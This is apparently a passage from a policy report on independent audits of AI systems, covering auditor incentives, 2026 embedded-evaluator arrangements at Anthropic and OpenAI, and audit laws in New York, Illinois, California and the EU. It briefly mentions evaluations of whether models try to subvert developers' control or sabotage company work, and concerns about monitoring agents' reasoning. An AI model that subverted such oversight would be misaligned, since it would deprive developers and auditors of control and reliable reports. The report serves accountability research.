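In one respect, the problem is worse for AI than the comparison suggests. Investors in those securities stood to lose their own money, so they had some reason to want strict ratings. Scholl makes the same point about buildings, whose buyers usually want them to meet fire codes. He thinks some AI buyers would be content with a verifier that requires very little, because much of the harm would fall on other people. An employer that buys a biased résumé tool may lose some good applicants, but most of the harm falls on the applicants, who neither choose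 the auditor nor see the report. Having the employer rather than the supplier pay for the audit therefore helps only if the employer wants to know about the bias.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these arrangements improves audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). State rules required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and send a report to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited how many factories one auditor could take on and how many years in a row it could audit the same one.

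The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose about half at random for a new system that ran for two years. In that group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
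- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other factories continued to hire and pay their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were above the legal limit, but repeat checks found that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the readings in this group falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

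The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to around 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and equipment were the same in both, so the difference must have come mostly from how the work was arranged.

A later survey found that factories in the group with the new system had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. That is a modest improvement, which would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report.

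Because the changes came together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, which helps a little to separate its effect, but other things may also have changed between the years. If the repeat checks mattered most, a regulator could let companies keep hiring their own auditors and recheck a fifth of the results. If random assignment mattered most, someone would have to take the choice of auditor away from companies, which they would resist much more. The fixed fee may also have helped just by covering the cost of real measurements, which an auditor who wins a contract with a low price may not be able to afford.

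Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could go back to a chimney and measure it again. A second auditor could likewise retest the claims that the résumé tool treats men and women alike and rarely invents qualifications. A claim that a developer would have noticed a model misbehaving during training is much harder to recheck, and the second auditor would need as much access as the first.

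### Who chose the assessors in 2026

The AI companies that promised outside assessment in September 2026 still choose their own assessors. The White House accord is voluntary, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI selecting their own reviewers. Reuters also reported that both companies had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

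Anthropic moved first, announcing in September that it would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client's audit fees, but it also sells services built on Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in 2025. Income from those services looks more like Andersen's consulting income than an audit fee does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, meaning that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

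Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR, the only evaluator in that tier in October, had six people working at Anthropic with company hardware and office space.

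Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms of both companies' arrangements follow.

| Assessor | Task | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing the company's risks | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but not veto findings |
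| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can talk to freely, and can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in one large training run; testing OpenAI's monitoring | Less expansive than METR had proposed |
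| Transluce at OpenAI | Reviewing the company's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

The restriction on Transluce may matter most because Transluce could not publish a serious fault it found in an internal research model, like the one that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. It could still tell OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

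Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

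Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, a commentator often critical of OpenAI, thought it had picked credible partners and welcomed the agreements, but argued that they fall short of the pledge. That seems fair. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose role looked to him like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

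Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money need other funding. METR relies on donations and, by its own account, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. AVERI, the audit institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $7.5 million at its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if audits become common, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says the employees know where the problems are and want more accountability. Some of them may also own shares in companies that AVERI wants audited, so knowing the names and amounts would help anyone weighing its advice. Apollo Research has announced that it is turning from a nonprofit into a public benefit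 corporation, a type of company that can take investors' money while committing to a public purpose.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied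 leaking intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three fired employees had violated its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report in KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The researchers' parting letter asked the company to keep its promise on outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and stay open to outside researchers. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations.

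Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the dismissals from the published evidence. OpenAI has not described the alleged violations, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how others see their dismissal. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was among the assessors it announced in November.

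The dispute may affect other employees even after it ends. Tips expose far more workplace fraud than auditors do, and the Hugging Face investigators relied on conversations with OpenAI's staff. An employee who has watched a colleague lose his job, apparently over how he spoke to an auditor, will probably say less to the next one. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's agreement requires it to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

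### Taking the choice away from the auditee

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that governments contribute too.

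A shared fund stops a company from rewarding a particular auditor, but the companies as a group could still prefer lenient auditors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. Contributors that can withdraw at any time have some influence over whoever runs the fund. A compulsory levy would avoid this, but it would require a law.

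A regulator could instead assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could choose at random, but only from firms qualified for the particular job, because an expert in employment software would be little use in an audit of biological risks. Only a handful of evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so the regulator may have few to choose from, and it would need enough expertise to decide which firms qualify.

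More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Having several auditors is especially valuable if all of them publish. In the earlier example, three auditors who each had a 70% chance of finding the fault gave the supplier a 66% chance of getting a clean report to show customers. If all three had to publish, there would be a 97% chance that at least one reported the fault. Both figures assume that the auditors miss the fault independently, which is optimistic if they use similar methods. An employer can get part of the benefit by requiring the supplier to disclose every audit it commissioned in the past two years, including unfinished ones.

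Cooling-off periods address a different problem, since an auditor who hopes for a job at the company being audited may go easy on it. After Enron, US law barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company for a year if certain senior executives there had recently worked on its audit. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In AI safety, the same few hundred people move between developers and evaluators, so a long ban would keep out some of the most capable auditors. Koivula and Tlaie also propose replacing a company's assessors after a set period. Gujarat's old rules required that too, but auditors there still reported false readings, so rotation is probably not enough if the company picks the replacement.

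### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants governments to license private verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations. In Scholl's summary, the government would set standards for outcomes, such as how often a system may cause a given harm, and license organisations to check whether developers meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that passed would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices about what to require. Another advantage is that verifiers would compete to develop better tests and could probably hire specialists more easily than a government agency.

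Scholl calls the plan "catastrophically flawed". He doubts that a licence would keep the facts out of politics, since vaccines remain a political issue despite good evidence that they are safe. His main objection is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks chose and paid the rating agencies. A verifier would then have every reason to apply the minimum the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this, but he argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods.

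His account of the incentives is convincing, and protection from lawsuits makes those incentives worse, because a developer would be buying something more valuable than a good reputation. The claim that random assignment would end useful competition is weaker. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for clients, but in the second year they earned more by being accurate. A licensing body could do something similar by planting faults, as in a proficiency test, and sending more work to the verifiers that found them.

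Much depends on whether the government would withdraw a licence. If it recognised only three verifiers and half the industry used one, it would face the same worry about concentration that Scholl says has protected the large accounting firms. It would also need its own evidence that a verifier had failed, ideally before a disaster. It could get that evidence by rechecking a random share of the verifiers' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but it would then have to employ people who can do the testing, which the plan was partly meant to avoid.

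## What legally required AI audits check

Two laws that both require an "independent audit" may have little else in common, because the auditor checks what each law specifies. Most of the differences concern what the auditor must examine, whether anyone has to run the system, who may do the audit, and what the public gets to see.

New York City has enforced a law on audits of hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 whose main duties begin in 2028 and 2029. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires suppliers to check certain systems before sale, sometimes with an outside body.

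| Law | What the auditor must examine | Must anyone run the system? | Who may audit | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and ethnic group | Not if records of past use exist | Anyone independent of the tool, its supplier and the employer | A summary of the rates and ratios |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Whether the platform met its duties under the Act | Sometimes; tests are one of several methods | An independent firm with proven expertise, chosen by the platform | The report, without confidential parts |
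| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Compliance with safety-plan and disclosure duties; internal controls | No | A third party with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest | A summary and a redacted report |
| California, AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | Details of the auditor, but not the report |
| California, SB 813 | Nothing; it creates a voluntary status for verifiers | No | Auditors that the state designates | The criteria for designation |
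| EU, AI Act, self-assessment | The supplier's quality system and technical file | Yes, the supplier | The supplier itself | A declaration and a database entry |
| EU, AI Act, notified body | The same, from outside | The body must, if the supplier's tests do not satisfy it | A designated body | The certificate's details |

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. A city rule requires the auditor to calculate, at minimum, the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

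Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio for the tool. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies once it has published the figures and given applicants the required notices. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the publicity might push the employer to change the tool. But because the city sets no criterion for judging the figures, it requires something closer to a measurement than to an audit as ISO defines it.

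The auditor does not have to run the tool either. In the rule's worked example, a supplier collects records from several employers and passes them to the auditor, who finds that the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), a ratio of 0.98. The law calls this "testing", although the auditor only divides numbers that the supplier provided. The rule's minimum requirements do not include checking that the records are complete. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rule also leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

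The required figures can mislead even when the records are good. The rule's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have made it 0.90. The required calculations do not include a margin of error, although the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. Pooling jobs can also make the ratios misleading, even in large samples. In the earlier example of engineering and care jobs, where women did worse in both, a pooled audit would publish a ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.74 for men.

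For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it doesn't capture differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each sex score above the median, and the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, but an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

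Auditors can check more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have published audits under the law, adds criteria on how the organisation controls the risk of bias and decides which harms to deal with. The legal minimum is a calculation simple enough that the auditing firm Eticas.ai has built software for it, and an employer who wants a cheap audit can buy only that calculation. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), the firm's founder and its lead data scientist include data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the challenges they met.

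The independence rules are fairly strict. They bar anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or the supplier, or hold a material financial interest in either. The city does not check auditors' competence. It keeps no list of approved auditors because the law does not require auditors to have its approval, according to city guidance quoted in Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*.

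Such an audit would address only claim (a) of the résumé tool's four claims, on equal treatment of men and women, and only through the results for past applicants. An auditor could meet every requirement without finding an invented qualification or a line of hidden text. Claim (d) could even exempt the tool from the law. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters review every rejection might argue that none of these applies, and an outsider could not easily learn that the reviews take six seconds.

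### How the New York law has worked

Few employers published audit results at first. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find only five companies' results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and others (2024) of nineteen published audits in the first six months. These numbers are small for a city of New York's size, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply.

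The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post. The post also reports that the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line and that 3 reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells the audits the law requires, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

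Better telephone routing would probably not produce many more complaints, because applicants learn that a tool is screening them from a notice the employer must send, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send it.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, according to the blog post, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and method, and public posting. If all 17 were real, the department had found about 6% of the problems. Nobody has established that they were, and the department would not commit to investigating all of them. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the recheck provides no evidence about employers that published none.

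The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including the use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

That may change under a new commissioner. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a late-November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the city plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that the department has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale expects broader enforcement and mentions the hiring law among the rules the department applies to algorithms. But the department's most prominent recent case, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery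 company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), a New York City law, requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000. But there were only two complaints in two years, so most employers had little reason to expect a penalty.

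### Audits of online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an outside firm to judge whether it has met its duties under the Act. These include assessing the risks that its design and algorithms create, such as the spread of illegal content, and taking reasonable steps to reduce them. The firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first reports appeared in late 2024.

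These audits go well beyond New York's. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, and the European Commission's rules for auditors list experiments on algorithmic systems as a possible method. The audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the year before, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. Its fee must not depend on the result. The platform publishes the report with confidential information removed, and if the opinion is not positive, it must also explain what it will do about the recommendations.

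A duty to publish a contact address is easy to check, but a duty to assess risks diligently and reduce them by reasonable measures requires the auditor to decide how much risk is too much. An auditor who must sign an opinion on the second kind of duty has good reason to check that the platform held the meetings, wrote the assessment and assigned someone to follow it up, because those findings are easier to defend than a view on whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers. Smaller specialists might be more willing to test the algorithm, but according to one person interviewed for *Going pro?*, most of the work has gone to the Big Four.

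### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, makes it the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, so for now its effects can only be judged from the text.

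The developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the company's own use of its models, but the Act does not set the thresholds or safeguards. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power.

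Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for a month before release, and once gives them only three weeks. Another promises to "consider expert input where appropriate" and consults nobody. The auditor would report a deviation at the first company and perhaps nothing at the second, even though the second company's safety programme is much weaker. Because the framework is published, outsiders can at least see how little the second company promised.

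The auditor does not have to run a model. The developer must provide all the "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but it is unclear whether these include the model itself. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site, and may restrict taking notes or keeping copies. These limits protect secrets, but they would greatly slow the kind of check that exposed gaps in the Hugging Face records.

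One clause in the part of the Act under audit could still lead an auditor to test a model, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor might want to test that claim. But the clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could therefore review the tests the developer relied on and conclude that it complied, even if a new test would have shown the statement to be wrong.

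The audit may also cover less than summaries of the law suggest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The Act's text limits the audit to the section on the framework and public reports, and the duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours is in another section. The auditor would examine the developer's plan for handling incidents, but it is less clear whether the auditor must also look for unreported ones.

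Illinois law requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced AI models. It does not require the auditor to pass an examination, hold a licence or join a register. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) concludes that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit if that profession grew, but their description of the gap is accurate. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a set of controls but lack experience with advanced models, while specialist evaluators know the models but lack auditing experience.

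The Act forbids an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other. A research partnership need not involve one, so the argument that the Act forbids the research relationships many evaluators have with developers goes too far. The Act also allows the developer to pay the auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the audit's result. It does not define a financial interest, so someone will have to decide whether harder cases count, such as METR's free computing credits and Accenture's income from services built on Anthropic's models.

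Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and the Act entitles them to see the report "with redactions" on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to sometimes obtain one.

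Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. According to Levi and colleagues, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer may instead comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as demanding in substance.

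### California's registry and verifiers

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to buy an audit. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

The law's scope depends on how it defines a covered audit. Such an audit assesses only the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law. On the most natural reading, the auditor examines those controls, processes and systems rather than the model itself. An earlier version of the bill covered any audit "of an AI system or model" that a state statute required an independent third party to do, which would have included an audit of the model's behaviour if a statute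 had required one.

The final wording still leaves some room for behavioural tests. The filter that removes hidden text from résumés is a control implemented for an AI system. If state law required employers to have a working filter, an auditor could hardly assess it without sending hidden text through it. The same applies to a monitor meant to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. It does not apply to questions about the model itself, such as how often it invents a qualification, unless state law requires a control on that error. Even where the definition leaves room for a test, it does not require one, because an auditor who reads the filter's specification and interviews the engineer has also assessed a control.

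A company that only measures how models behave may therefore not need to register. Buyers could also easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a registered auditor is qualified to test a system. The law does not require auditors to pass an exam, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must list their certificates, the standards they apply, and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, though they may redact trade secrets from the description of their procedures. Disclosing the basis for accuracy claims could be useful, because an auditor that claims to find 90% of faults would have to explain why it believes so, and an employer could ask whether the evidence includes planted faults.

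Under the law, the people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary", including any specialist expertise the subject requires, so no single member needs all of it. This matches what practitioners told Groves and colleagues about teams. Nobody checks the team before the audit starts, but the agency may investigate after a complaint and can remove the auditor from the register.

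The most valuable provision is probably the requirement that the report describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. An auditor of the résumé tool who could not examine scanned applications would have to disclose that. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to customers. The law treats licensed accountants as having met its detailed requirements on reports and independence if their report addresses the required subject matter and they follow their profession's standards.

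The independence rules bar auditors from assessing their own work and from looking for a job with the company during the audit. An auditor may not assign someone to the audit who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months. The earlier version of the law would also have stopped auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law dropped that rule, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends, provided nobody discussed the job during the audit.

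The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply to become state-designated "independent verification organisations". By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending it. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. These requirements emphasise testing much more than the definition of a covered AI audit does, although the law repeats that definition word for word.

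SB 813 resembles the plan for licensed private verifiers that Fathom promotes, but omits the protection from liability that is the plan's main attraction for developers. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This partly answers Scholl's objection, since a developer cannot get protection from liability by choosing a lenient verifier, but it also gives developers much less reason to hire a verifier. Designated organisations must report their methods and funding to the agency and the legislature each year, but not their findings.

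Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards later audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, the definition matters more, because legislators may copy it into later laws.

### When the EU's AI Act requires an outside check

The AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but the supplier assesses it, without an outside auditor, under a procedure called internal control. The same applies to credit scoring and most other uses on the high-risk list. The supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, check its own quality system and technical file, and confirm that its development process matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and enters the system in an EU database. The required CE mark on a résumé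 tool therefore shows an employer only that the supplier has declared that the tool passed.

Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits sometimes need an assessment by a notified body, the kind of organisation that assessed PIP's implants. The supplier may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the official European standards. If it has not, or if no suitable standards exist, it must use a notified body. AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the approval procedure for those products, with some of the AI Act's checks added.

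Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body reviews the quality system and the technical file, and can access the training and testing data sets where its work requires this. It may ask the supplier for more evidence or more tests. If the supplier's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can examine the trained model's internals only if necessary and after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. On later visits it may test the system again.

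This is stronger than the rules that applied to PIP, under which ordering tests of the implants was optional. The trigger has the same weakness as the duty in *Schmitt*, though, because the body has to test only if it is dissatisfied with the supplier's own tests. A supplier that filed only its clean results would give the body little reason to be dissatisfied. Whether the body ever runs the system would then depend on how sceptical its reviewers are and whether they ask for the test logs as well as the test report.

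An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to National Law Review. After those dates, a substantial modification will require a new assessment. If the company that rents out the language model behind the résumé tool replaces that model, the tool's supplier will have to decide whether the change is substantial. National authorities can question that decision later, but nobody outside the supplier has to approve it before the new version starts screening applicants.

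## Judging a finished audit report

An employer considering the résumé tool will often receive a finished report that the supplier commissioned. The conclusion is usually on the first page, but it is best read last, because a reader who has already seen "no significant issues" tends to read the rest as support.

### An order of reading

The first things to check are who paid the auditor, who chose it and who set the scope. If the supplier did all three, the report may still be right, but its list of exclusions is worth reading closely.

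The reader can next check the version and the dates, because a report that gives only a product's name cannot be matched to the version the employer has installed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR states that one review covers the text of 11 February and another the text of 3 March, and an appendix explains how the two reviews differ. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when one of them changes.

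The next step is to separate what the auditor ran from what the auditor read. "Tested" usually means that somebody ran the system, and "reviewed" that somebody read a document, but "verified" could mean either. METR (2025) makes clear what evidence it used in an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risks. Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which METR read or heard. This was a reasonable way to judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound, but it would be a poor way to measure an error rate.

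For each test the auditor ran, the report should give the number of cases, how the auditor chose them, the number of failures and the range of plausible failure rates. "No errors in our sample" may mean the auditor looked at ten summaries, and finding no errors in ten summaries is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

The next step is to find out what the supplier refused or redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discloses that METR's earlier work drew on five passages missing from Anthropic's public text, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they cannot check. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors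 do. If the company publishes only a summary, they want the auditor to confirm that it is fair. A report that mentions no limits is suspicious, and California will require registered auditors to disclose theirs.

When a report calls a finding "resolved", the supplier may have promised a repair, made one, or made one that the auditor then retested. A useful retest is dated and uses new cases, because a supplier can fix the dozen summaries the auditor complained about without fixing the tool. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's section on automated research, so readers can see what changed. It also promised a further update if changes in Anthropic's final text affected METR's opinions.

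The next step is to compare the report's conclusion with its tests. A test that swapped names on résumés supports a conclusion about names, which is much narrower than "the tool is fair".

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, which can include AI systems. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level", then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, fewer than 1% of summaries contain an invented qualification". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, such as "nothing has come to our attention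 that causes us to believe the supplier's figure is materially wrong".

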